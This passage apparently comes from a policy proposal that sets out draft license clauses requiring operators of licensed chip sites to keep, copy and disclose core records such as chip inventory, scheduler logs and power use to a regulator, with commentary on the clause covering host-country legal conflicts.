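> (1) "Core records" are the chip inventory, scheduler logs, access logs and hourly totals of power use and chip utilization for each licensed site. They do not include customer content. (2) At least once every 24 hours, the licensee must copy new core records to a server in the United States and keep each copy for three years as its own business record. It may replace people's names with codes if it keeps the key in a separate place, with a backup. (3) Every hour, the licensee must send the regulator a digest of each server's logs for the previous hour, using a method the regulator has approved. (4) If the regulator demands core records in writing, the licensee must deliver them within 14 days at its own expense. (5) If another company runs the scheduler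 at a licensed site, the licensee must obtain a contractual right to copy that site's core records at any time. (6) Before a site begins operating, the licensee must file an opinion from a lawyer qualified in the host country on whether the licensee can lawfully comply with clauses 2 to 5. It must file a new opinion within 30 days of any relevant change in the law. (7) If host country law forbids any of the copying required by clause 2, the licensee must identify that law and copy everything else. It must keep a second copy of the records it cannot copy to the United States at least 500 kilometers from the site, in a place that host country law permits. It must also name a public authority that has agreed to send those records to the regulator within 30 days of a request. The regulator may refuse to license a site if no authority agrees. (8) The licensee must report any loss of core records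 within 72 hours and explain which copies survive. (9) The regulator must use core records only to enforce this license, unless a statute or court order requires otherwise.

The distance in clause 7 is based on the failure of Amazon's Gulf data centers, where the sites in each region were within 100 kilometers of each other. The 30 days match the time SISSE has to give its opinion, so the French site could meet the clause only if the French authority acted as soon as SISSE finished.

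Clause 7 would probably cause the most argument. An operator could lose a license because a foreign government refused to cooperate, even though the operator had done everything it could. But the operator would learn of the refusal before opening the site, when it could still build somewhere else.
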